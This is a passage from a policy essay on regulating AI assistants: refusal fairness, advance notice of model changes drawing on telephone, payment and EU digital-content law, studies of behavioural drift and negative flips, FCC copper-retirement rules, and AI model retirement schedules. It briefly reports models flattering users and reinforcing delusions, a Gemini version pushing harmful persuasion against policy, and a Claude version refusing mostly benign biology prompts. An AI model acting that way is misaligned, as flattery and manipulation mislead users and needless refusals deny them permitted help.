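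An assistant needs more freedom to refuse because it supplies the help itself. Asking how to make a pathogen spread more easily may be lawful, and a duty to answer every lawful question would then force the provider to explain. Providers also face lawsuits over answers they did give. In the case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be unfair to compel an answer and then hold the provider liable for giving it, so a duty to answer would need to come with some immunity, which would weaken the provider's incentive to prevent harm.

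A mirrored-request rule is easier to reconcile with safety because it would let a provider refuse to write a message giving voters the wrong polling date, as long as it did so regardless of which party the message was meant to hurt. Anthropic's September tests included 300 harmful election requests and 300 harmless ones. Without system instructions, Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. It did less well in longer adversarial conversations, responding appropriately in 90% of them. These results show that a model can refuse harmful political requests without refusing political questions generally, but not whether its mistakes favoured one party.

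Some evenly applied safeguards will still affect one side more. A filter for weapon-making instructions may block more questions from supporters of gun rights than from supporters of gun control. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that training a model to avoid certain content can introduce bias by accident. An auditor who looked only at total refusals might push the provider to weaken the filter or to refuse harmless questions from the other side to even up the numbers. A better test would change the political viewpoint in a request while keeping the danger the same. If the model refuses to explain how to convert a rifle to automatic fire to both a gun-rights activist and a gun-control campaigner, the safeguard should stand, but if it refuses only the activist, the provider should have to fix that.

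## Notice before an assistant's behaviour changes

A law could let providers decide what their assistants refuse but require them to warn customers before changing it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' letters by urgency. A new version may sort them better on average but start marking a few urgent letters as routine. With two weeks' warning and early access, the hospital can test the new version on old letters and may find the mistake before it affects a patient.

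### Telephone networks, payment contracts and digital content

American telephone law has had a rule like this since 1996. Section 251(c)(5) of the Communications Act requires incumbent local telephone companies, the former local monopolies, to give "reasonable public notice" of changes that affect how other companies connect to their networks. Competitors needed those networks to reach customers, so an unannounced change could interrupt their service. *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes*, a set of FCC proposals from 2025, calls this a "notice-only provision". A company replacing copper wires with fibre must announce the change, but Section 251(c)(5) does not require it to ask permission.

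The FCC's final order, *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (March 2026), simplified the procedure. Companies no longer file their notices with the agency, the agency no longer publishes its own, and connected companies no longer have a formal process for objecting. The FCC had received no opposing comments on more than 400 filings in two years. But companies must still post planned changes where anyone can read them for free, and must directly warn connected telephone companies and emergency-call providers about copper retirements and short-notice changes. The FCC decided against ending the duty to give notice altogether because unannounced changes could disrupt other companies' services and emergency calls.

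By June 2024 the incumbents had only about 25% of retail landline and internet-based voice connections, so the FCC evidently thought notice was useful even without a monopoly. The duty protects connected companies directly and callers only indirectly. No rule under this section requires a telephone company to notify its own callers of a network change, although companies usually do. In AI, the closest equivalents to the connected companies are API customers, who have software to test and can warn their own users.

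Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank or payment firm must propose a change to a customer's account terms at least two months before it takes effect. Under the contract, silence can count as acceptance, but the customer may leave free of charge before the change takes effect. Changes to interest or exchange rates can take effect immediately if they favour the customer, or if they follow a reference rate named in the contract.

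This rule does not cover AI assistants. It would transfer easily to an AI company's prices, usage policy or terms on personal data. It suits model changes less well, because two months is a long time to hold back an improvement. A bank customer can also read a new clause and know what will change, while a business that reads a description of a new model learns much less about how its own software will behave.

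Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive already applies to AI assistants. Since 2022 it has protected consumers who pay for a digital service or provide more personal data than the company needs to supply it. That covers a paid ChatGPT subscription and probably many free accounts. A provider may make changes that aren't needed to keep the service as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason for them, the consumer pays nothing extra and the provider explains them clearly.

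If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to cancel free of charge. This right to cancel does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

It is unclear how much an assistant must change before this right applies. The test for harm is objective, so someone who dislikes a new model's tone may have no claim, while someone whose assistant stops reading their documents probably does. Article 19 does not cover corrections that only restore what the contract promised, so a provider can fix many faults without waiting. The exception for keeping the old version gives providers a mild incentive to leave earlier models in the app's menu. The exception would not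 help with an old model that had a serious fault, since that model might no longer meet the contract.

Article 19 protects consumers, and it covers business customers only where a member state has extended it to them. The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation generally requires 15 days' notice of changed terms and lets business users leave, but it covers services such as marketplaces and app stores, through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. It does not normally apply to an API customer, which buys access to a model to build into its own product. It would more plausibly cover a directory of other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. Even there, the notice rule concerns contract terms, and a model's behaviour can change while the terms stay the same.

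The P2B Regulation may be repealed. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal among the European Commission's plans to simplify digital law. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation's definitions, so legislators would need to amend that Act first. The AI omnibus agreed in May 2026 is a separate measure from the repeal, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

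### What providers announce now

AI companies already publish a lot about their models voluntarily. Release notes list new models and features. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, though the models may not behave that way. System cards report new models' safety tests, but they usually come out on the day of release, when customers have no time to prepare.

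In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose changes made after release. OpenAI received 23 of 37 points, Anthropic 20, Google 18 and Meta 8. One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author checked the evidence. Eight of the nine kept public release notes, but no more than four documented changes in how existing models behaved, and only two flagged changes that mattered for safety.

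Aliases are a particular problem. All nine companies offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently used. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven providers with a consumer app disclosed which snapshot the app was running.

Instructions and filters can change without any announcement. Anthropic has published the main instructions for its Claude apps since 2024, which is a good practice, but outsiders usually can't see a provider's filters. Companies don't always intend unannounced changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions for Grok on X.

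Providers sometimes do not know that an update will change an assistant's behaviour enough to warrant notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A duty to announce "significant" changes would therefore miss some of the worst ones unless it also required providers to test for them.

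### How much behaviour changes

The best-known study of such changes is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Half the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it scored about as well as if it had given the same answer every time. The March version had followed an instruction to reason step by step, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version averaged four. GPT-4 may have stopped following the instruction without losing any mathematical ability, but a customer whose software depended on the instruction would have had the same problem either way.

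Some variation in an assistant's answers is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study, a single version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A change of three percentage points might therefore mean nothing, but a change of more than 30 points on the prime-number test is far larger than this noise.

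API customers could choose between the two versions in the 2023 study. People using an alias cannot choose, and the model can change greatly while the name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The paper compared the results with an August benchmark run that used the same opening messages.

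In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the balance had reversed. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which may explain the change. It published test results for that update more than three weeks later. The reversal is large, though fourteen conversations are too few to make the ratios precise.

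This change was probably for the better, and a long notice period would have kept a worse model in service. Kirgis and colleagues also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app. Users of one product may therefore learn very little from a notice about the other.

Customers can't assume that a new version of a model will be stricter or more permissive than the last, because refusals have changed in both directions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by contrast, newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors.

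A newer version also isn't necessarily safer than the last. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025, would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. The May version tried very often on extreme topics, contrary to Google's policy, and the June version tried much less often.

An assistant's behaviour can also change on just one subject. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose sharply while GPT-5's did not. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less overall, but not the changes in particular categories. A notice that gave only a total refusal rate would not have shown those changes either.

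Snapshots have a better record, at least at OpenAI. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 API endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words or fragments of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that the provider had changed the model or how it ran the model.

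They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which many companies host. A hosting company can compress an open model or alter the software that runs it, though customers may expect such a model to be especially stable. The method can't show whether a change mattered to users, and it would usually miss a separate filter. The sample did not include Anthropic's or Google's own APIs.

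### When the average rises and a task breaks

A "negative flip" is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Asked to pick the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that become wrong:

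negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model completes 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly. The new model fixes 80 of the 200 failures but breaks 40 of the 800 successes. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, and the developer could fairly call this an improvement in a release note. But the negative flip rate, the share of earlier successes that now fail, is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. If a customer's product depends on 20 tasks that used to work, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is about 64%.

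In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, to separate lasting changes from random variation. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but while Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions, it did reliably worse on 254. If each question had been a different customer's task, about one customer in eight would have been worse off after the upgrade.

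Those 254 deteriorations are within the range of chance, which could produce up to 299 when Cacioli randomly swapped the labels of the two versions, so they do not prove that Qwen 3 has a special tendency to get worse. But the individual changes were large. At least half of the questions that reliably changed moved by nine or more answers out of ten. The changes also differed by subject. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm looking only at the average would have wrongly expected an improvement.

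Both negative-flip studies used small open models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their rates may not hold for frontier assistants. The 23 new refusals in *RefusalBench* are some evidence that frontier assistants have this problem too, though deliberate changes in safety policy may cause different failures than ordinary retraining does.

Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that might predict which tasks an update will break, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. None worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, because going back also loses answers the new model had improved. Customers therefore need to test their own tasks, so a chance to try the new version is more useful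 to them than a long description of it.

### What a useful notice would contain

A notice to API customers should let them decide quickly whether they need to do anything. It would include:

- the aliases and products affected, and the date of the change;
- whether the provider is changing the weights, the instructions or a filter;
- the behaviour it means to change, and any known losses as well as gains;
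- test results by type of task, with negative flips and refusals of harmless requests counted separately;
- how to try the new version, and whether customers can stay on the old one.

Consumers need much less. A short message in the app could tell them that the default model will change, what they are likely to notice and whether they can keep the old one. Most would have no use for benchmark scores.

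Advance notice need not delay improvements much. A provider can release a new snapshot immediately for anyone who wants it, and move the alias two or four weeks later. Little evidence exists on how long testing takes, so any fixed notice period would be partly a guess. Corrections too urgent to wait would need an exception, which the provider would explain afterwards.

### What should trigger it

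EU guidance on AI often uses terms such as "material" change without defining them clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A large change in abilities, or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour across a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to the instructions, filters or other components around the model would require a log entry within a fixed time.

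Moving an alias to different weights is the easiest trigger to apply, because it is a definite event that the provider controls. The provider should have to announce every such move in advance, without having to judge whether the new model is better or worse. The negative-flip studies suggest that it is usually better for some customers and worse for others.

Advance notice is harder for changes to instructions and filters, because a provider may make many small edits. Testing their effects is more sensible than announcing each one. The test should compare answers case by case, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. It should also discount the differences that appear when the same version answers the same prompt twice. As with the mirrored political requests, some of the prompts would need to stay secret. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest rotating them, but admit that this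 would not completely stop providers from tuning their models to the test.

Outsiders also need a way to check that a provider has given notice when it should. At the time of the study, none of the nine providers let anyone confirm that the model behind its API was the one in its safety report, and six had terms that restricted or might restrict benchmarking. Legal protection for good-faith testing, which Abraham and Bucknall recommend, would be cheap and useful. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint by the method of Chauvin and colleagues costs about 14 cents a year and would catch many unannounced changes to a snapshot, as long as the API keeps returning token probabilities.

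### How notice could do harm

Customers who receive an email about every edited instruction will soon stop reading the emails. The 400 telephone filings that drew no opposition may be a sign of this, though some companies may have read them, prepared and had no reason to object. It would be sensible to copy the FCC's solution, which is to post all changes on a public page and send direct messages to the businesses most likely to be affected. For AI, software should also be able to read the public page, so that customers can set alerts for the models they use. Only two of the nine providers offered a machine-readable feed.

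Disclosing filters carries a more serious risk. If Anthropic announced on Monday that a filter for a newly discovered attack would start on Friday, attackers would learn that the attack worked and how long they had to use it. A detailed description of the filter could also help them get around it afterwards.

But complete secrecy harms legitimate users, who can't tell a deliberate restriction, such as the covert limits on Claude Fable 5, from their own mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep a filter's workings secret but disclose, once it is running, which kinds of legitimate request it may block and how to appeal. If even this disclosure would help an attacker, the provider could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish them when the danger has passed.

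## How telephone and gas companies get permission to end a service

An American telephone company needs the FCC's permission to end a service, as opposed to just changing its network. Notice alone would give customers time to prepare but leave the decision to the company. The retirement of copper telephone lines is now testing the permission rule on a large scale. The lines are expensive to maintain and few people still use them, but some remaining customers have no equally reliable alternative.

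### What section 214 requires

Congress added the rule to section 214 of the Communications Act in 1943, partly because it feared that mergers would cut off service in wartime. A carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community, or to part of one, until the FCC certifies that this will not harm the "public convenience and necessity" now or in the future. The FCC weighs five factors:

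- the financial effect on the carrier of continuing the service;
- the need for the service in general;
- the need for the particular facilities;
- any higher charges for the alternatives;
- whether adequate alternatives exist and are available.

Except in emergencies, which have their own procedure, the carrier must notify affected customers no later than the day it applies to end the service. It must also notify the state's governor, the state's utility commission and the Secretary of Defense. The application describes the services that would remain and names the other companies offering them. An officer of the carrier certifies that the information is true. A carrier replacing an old voice line with a different technology must also describe the people affected and state any difference in price.

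FCC staff have ten business days to publish a notice of a carrier's application to end a service or tell the carrier what is missing. Customers, competitors and state officials then have 15 days to object. A state can ask a federal court to stop a carrier that ends a service without permission, but it cannot veto a closure that the FCC has approved. The carrier must warn customers by letter that the FCC will normally approve the request unless they would have no reasonable substitute or the public would be harmed in some other way.

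Section 214 protects people's ability to communicate. The FCC says the section does not guarantee that any particular service will remain available, or that customers can keep buying it from the same company. On that principle, OpenAI could retire GPT-4o as long as its users could move to another capable assistant.

### Abandoning gas service

Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act of 1938 sets a similar standard but a more demanding procedure. An interstate gas company may not abandon its facilities, or the service they provide, until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has given interested parties a hearing. FERC must then find that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing, or that the public convenience or necessity permits the company to stop. The law does not cover the local companies that pipe gas to homes, which state regulators oversee.

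The duty to continue a service can outlast the business reason for it. In *United Gas Pipe Line v. McCombs* (1979), gas producers had stopped supplying a pipeline after their wells ran dry. Years later, drillers found more gas deeper under the same land and sold it to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the pipeline was still entitled to the gas because nobody had obtained permission to abandon the service.

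A rule this strict could require an AI provider to keep serving a model after its contracts with customers had expired. The rule made more sense for gas, since a town at the end of one pipeline may have no other supply. But FERC has loosened it even for gas. It now gives advance permission for many transport services to end when their contracts do, and it lets pipelines abandon some smaller facilities if nobody protests within 60 days.

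### The 2016 replacement test

In 2016 the FCC adopted the Adequate Replacement Test for carriers that wanted quick approval to replace copper voice service. The new service had to reach every affected customer, with performance and availability substantially similar to the old service. It had to meet standards for emergency calls, network security and access for disabled people. It also had to work with devices that depended on the old lines, such as burglar alarms and medical monitors, although this requirement was due to expire in 2025. A carrier that could not pass the test could still apply, but it went through a slower review.

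No carrier applied under the test for nearly eight years. AT&T was the first, in 2024, after performance testing had delayed its application by several months. In 2018, the FCC had added another route for areas where customers had more than one alternative, but carriers used it only eight times in almost seven years.

The FCC concluded that both tests had discouraged carriers from replacing old networks. The record suggests that the 2016 test was impractical as a fast route to approval. That is a reason to simplify the measurements, but it does not show that they measured the wrong things. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, defended the test because it required a comparable service, not just one that could reach 911. A mobile phone may reach 911 but drop so many calls that it is a poor replacement for a landline.

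### The 2026 rule

The FCC's order of March 2026 replaced both tests with one rule. An application to replace old voice service can now receive automatic approval if the carrier certifies that at least one of these is available in every affected location:

- a telephone service over a broadband network that the company offering it owns or has the right to use;
- a mobile service with speeds of at least 5 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 1 for uploads, according to the FCC's coverage standards;
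- a voice service that a company must offer in return for money from one of the FCC's newer rural subsidy programmes;
- the carrier's own alternative, if its internal tests show substantially similar performance and availability;
- another company's widely available alternative, if public information supports the same conclusion.

Services in the last two categories must also connect to the ordinary telephone network and to 911. The order is inconsistent about how long the carrier must already have offered its own alternative. Its summary says six months, its detailed discussion says 60 days, and the rule itself sets no minimum.

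The FCC no longer requires most of the measuring. A mobile service counts as a replacement if the coverage map shows it is fast enough, even though rural telephone companies told the agency that the maps were unreliable in many places. The maps seem to have improved, though they can still be wrong about a particular house. Almost 81% of the challenges filed in the first half of 2022 succeeded, compared with about 9% in the same period of 2025.

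The FCC also declined to require replacement services to work with older alarms. The alarm industry had said that five million installed panels still sent their signals in a way designed for telephone lines. The FCC replied that manufacturers had known for almost a decade that the old protection would expire, and that a carrier cannot control how another company sets up its network. Both points are fair, but some customers could still be left with alarms that don't work.

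Carriers must show where each replacement is available, using the smallest practicable areas, such as census blocks or ZIP codes. The FCC rejected a proposal to make them name the replacement for each address. Lacking that detail, counties and agencies in Virginia and New Jersey soon had to ask which locations would lose copper service and what would replace it, according to Neenan (2026) in *State Regulators Concerned About Verizon, Fidium Copper Retirement*.

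An eligible application to end a service now takes effect on the 31st day after the FCC's public notice, unless the FCC intervenes. Dominant carriers, those with market power, previously had to wait 60 days. They had filed about 12 applications a year since 2013, and about a tenth drew objections. Over the previous five years, the FCC had removed 11 applications, across all carriers, from automatic approval, nine of them because of a government shutdown. It later approved all 11. Refusals appear to be rare, though carriers may not file applications they expect the FCC to reject.

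USTelecom, the carriers' trade association, wanted the FCC to go further and let a carrier end a service with notice alone, without permission, if it could attest that alternatives existed. The FCC refused, saying it needed customers' objections and its own review to confirm that a replacement was available. It did exempt companies that resell another carrier's old voice service. If the wholesale carrier ends the service, the reseller only has to tell its customers, because it has no network of its own to keep running. A software company that built its product on Claude would be in the same position if Anthropic retired the model it used.

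### Closing to new customers, and the states

Carriers no longer need to apply before they stop accepting new customers for old voice services, telephone service over copper broadband, or data services slower than 25 Mbps for downloads and 3 Mbps for uploads. Existing customers can keep the service until the carrier gets permission to end it completely. The carrier must tell them what alternatives they have and roughly when it plans to seek that permission.

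The order also bars states from making a carrier continue an interstate service that the FCC has let it end, or a service that combines interstate and local calls so closely that nobody can regulate them separately. The FCC did not strike down any particular state law, so a carrier that thinks one conflicts with its permission has to ask for a ruling. Gomez (2026) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the order does not reach state laws on consumer protection, universal service or 911. Those laws will be hard to separate from the ones the order does reach, because a state's universal-service rules may require a carrier to keep serving remote homes.

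### AT&T in California

On 20 May 2026, AT&T asked the FCC for permission to end copper voice service in parts of the areas served by 360 telephone exchanges. AT&T said this would affect about 184,000 residential and 15,000 business customers, according to *What is happening at the Federal Level?*, a guide from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The FCC published notice of the request on 29 May and cleared it on 29 June, the 31st day after the notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Gets FCC Approval for Calif. Copper Retirement* (2026).

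AT&T's customers had much longer than a month to prepare. longform.social's *AT&T Asks FCC to Approve California Copper Retirement* (2026) describes AT&T's plan to stop accepting new customers for the old service from 19 July and end it no earlier than June 2027. AT&T offered existing customers three free months of its replacement, AT&T Phone – Advanced. Low-income customers on California's LifeLine programme would then pay $25 a month for two years.

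Six days before the approval, the consumer organisation The Utility Reform Network and a group representing rural counties asked FCC staff to take the application off the fast track. They argued that AT&T had not specified exactly which locations would lose service, and that California had not accepted the company's new phone service as a complete replacement, Neenan reports.

Federal approval did not settle the matter, because California still requires AT&T to act as the carrier of last resort, which must serve anyone in its territory who asks. AT&T says this forces it to keep the old service, and in September it was still pressing the FCC to override the requirement. *Opposition of the California Public Utilities Commission* disputes that the state's rules stand in the way of replacing copper. Both sides may be partly right. California seems willing to let the copper go, but Broadband Breakfast's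 *ISPs Want to Continue to Discontinue Copper Service* notes that the state has stricter requirements for the replacement. Hearn (2026) reports in *FCC Hits Pause on Verizon’s Copper Retirement Plan* that the California commission also appealed the approval to the FCC's three commissioners.

### Verizon in nine states

On 10 August, Verizon asked the FCC for permission to end copper service across parts of nine states. The network could reach 12 million locations, but only 277,000 of them, about 2%, used the service. Verizon proposed to replace it with telephone service over its fibre network, mobile service, or a landline substitute similar to AT&T's. The FCC had already approved its request to end copper service in eight other states, where 140,000 of 4.5 million locations still used it.

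This time local governments questioned whether the replacements would be available everywhere. On 25 September the FCC said it would not approve the application automatically because it needed more time, but that this was "not a final determination on the merits". It approved the request two months later (Neenan, 2026, *After Extended Review, FCC Approves Verizon Copper Retirement in Nine States*). The objections delayed the closure, which Verizon had hoped to begin in October, but did not stop it.

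### The cost of keeping old lines

*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) supports the new rules by citing one carrier's report that it spends about $6 billion a year on copper lines. AT&T puts the cost in California alone at $1 billion a year, for a network that serves 3% of the households in its territory there. Both figures come from the companies and overstate the savings, because the replacements also cost money to run. Carr expects carriers to invest the savings in modern networks, but the new rules do not require it. Still, some closures must be worthwhile when so few customers share the cost of a whole network.

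Copper telephone lines can also be unreliable. Thieves caused more than 4,000 outages on AT&T's California network in 2025, and about 2,000 more by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Extends Public Input Period on AT&T’s Petitions* (2026). Storms also bring down the poles that carry the wires.

But a working copper line carries its own power, while internet telephone service fails in a blackout unless the customer has a battery or generator. The Point Reyes Light's *Landlines at center of new showdown* reports that many Californian households depend on copper phones during fires, storms and earthquakes. State consumer advocates told the FCC that people over 65, rural residents and Native American tribes rely most on landlines. A customer with a medical monitor may need a new device as well as a new phone service.

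The cost argument is strong for most of the network but weak where the alternatives are poor. The FCC can take an application off the fast track to protect an isolated rural site, a small hospital or a customer with unusual accessibility needs, but it relies heavily on someone objecting in time. It has created a central docket for complaints, which carriers must tell customers how to use. Gomez, who supported the order, acknowledged that some customers lack internet access or the resources to navigate the process. These customers are often the ones who most need the old line.

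### Choices for an AI rule

The telephone rules show that a regulator can require permission without a long case each time. If approval is the default, a provider can plan its closures, and the regulator can concentrate on the few that look harmful. The weakness is the 15-day period for objections. A hospital would struggle to test a replacement model on its own records in that time, so a similar rule for AI would need to start the period earlier or make it longer.

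A replacement test would be harder to write for AI than for telephones. Any service that carries a clear call does most of what a landline did, so the FCC could reasonably list acceptable categories of replacement. "A newer model from the same provider" would be a much weaker category, because an update can raise average accuracy and still break a particular customer's task. But a test covering every task might go unused for years, like the one from 2016. Testing a few common uses and letting customers try both models side by side before the provider retires the old one would be more practical.

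Lawmakers should be wary of copying the word "impair" into a rule for AI. Impairing a telephone exchange's service means something like shortening its hours, but impairing an AI model could mean almost any change that some users dislike. If OpenAI retrained a model to stop encouraging delusions, people who had liked how it agreed with them could say the service was worse, and OpenAI might need permission to make the correction. A permission rule for AI should cover only the end of a service or a model.

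The easiest idea to borrow is closing an old model to new customers before retiring it. Existing customers keep the service until then, and fewer businesses will depend on the model when it ends. But this doesn't protect existing users if the model has a dangerous fault.

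## How AI companies retire models

An AI provider can retire a model without anyone's permission, on a date it chooses. The notice it promises depends on which product the customer uses.

### Written policies

OpenAI gives its longest notice to API customers. In the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations* page, it promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding, get at least three months. Preview models may get only about two weeks, so OpenAI advises against building important products on them. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

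Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* page also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, was released on 9 November 2026 and has an earliest retirement date of 9 November 2027. A business that adopts a new Claude model can therefore plan on about a year of service. For a business still using a model nearing retirement, OpenAI's six months' notice is more useful than Anthropic's 60 days.

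These dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude on Bedrock, as does Google for the version it manages on its cloud, so the same model can retire on different days for different customers. Anthropic emails its direct API customers about a retirement but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, objects to Google's retirement of its own Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one user's complaint is weak evidence of how Google usually treats its customers.

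Resellers can give more notice than the company that made the model. GitHub announced on 8 May 2025 that its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, would drop GPT-4o, and removed the model 90 days later, according to its *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025). The next day OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice.

OpenAI makes no comparable promise to ChatGPT users. Its *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that a model change can be upsetting and suggests personality settings and crisis support, but does not promise a minimum notice period.

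### The notice customers got

The table shows the number of days from announcement to shutdown. Most of the ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the rest of the dates come from the two companies' deprecation pages.

| Model | Product | Announced | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | Claude API | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 Jul 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Claude API | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 |
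| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude API | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude API | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude API | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude API | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude API | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-4-32k | OpenAI API | 6 Jun 2024 | 6 Jun 2025 | 365 |
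| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI API | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 91 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | OpenAI API | 18 Nov 2025 | 17 Feb 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 snapshot) | OpenAI API | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | OpenAI API | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 Jan 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 Jun 2026 | 30 |
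| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 Aug 2026 | 90 |

Anthropic has kept its promise of minimum notice, but it now gives little more than that. It has announced six rounds of retirements since December 2025, each with 60 to 62 days' notice, so the 189 days it gave for Opus 3 is a poor guide to current practice. Sixty days may be enough for a small software company but is short for a hospital that has to get the change approved.

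OpenAI has recently given about six months' notice before retiring its main API models. The preview models on its retirement list got about three months or more, though OpenAI warns that notice for previews could be as short as two weeks. Two specialised variants got a few days less than three months in early 2026, but the written minimum may be newer than those announcements. OpenAI's practice has improved since March 2023, when it gave three days' notice before ending its Codex models.

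In June 2024, OpenAI closed GPT-4-32k to new users about a year before shutting it down. Telephone companies now also close old copper services to new customers before ending them.

Advance notice helps customers less if they can't rebuild what they lose. Businesses that have fine-tuned an OpenAI model, which means training it further on their own examples, lose the tuned model when OpenAI retires the underlying one. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training there. A business whose tuned model is retired after that date may have plenty of notice but no way to make an equivalent with OpenAI.

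### The removal of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model after the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all" and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5.

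Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. Sam Altman said that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could keep GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to offer it. By 12 August the model was back in the menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

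On 18 November 2025, OpenAI told API customers that it would retire "chatgpt-4o-latest", the alias for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, the following February. It had not yet set a date for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat. ChatGPT users learned on 29 January 2026 that they would lose the model on 13 February. They had 15 days' notice, while API customers, whose access ended in the same week, had 91.

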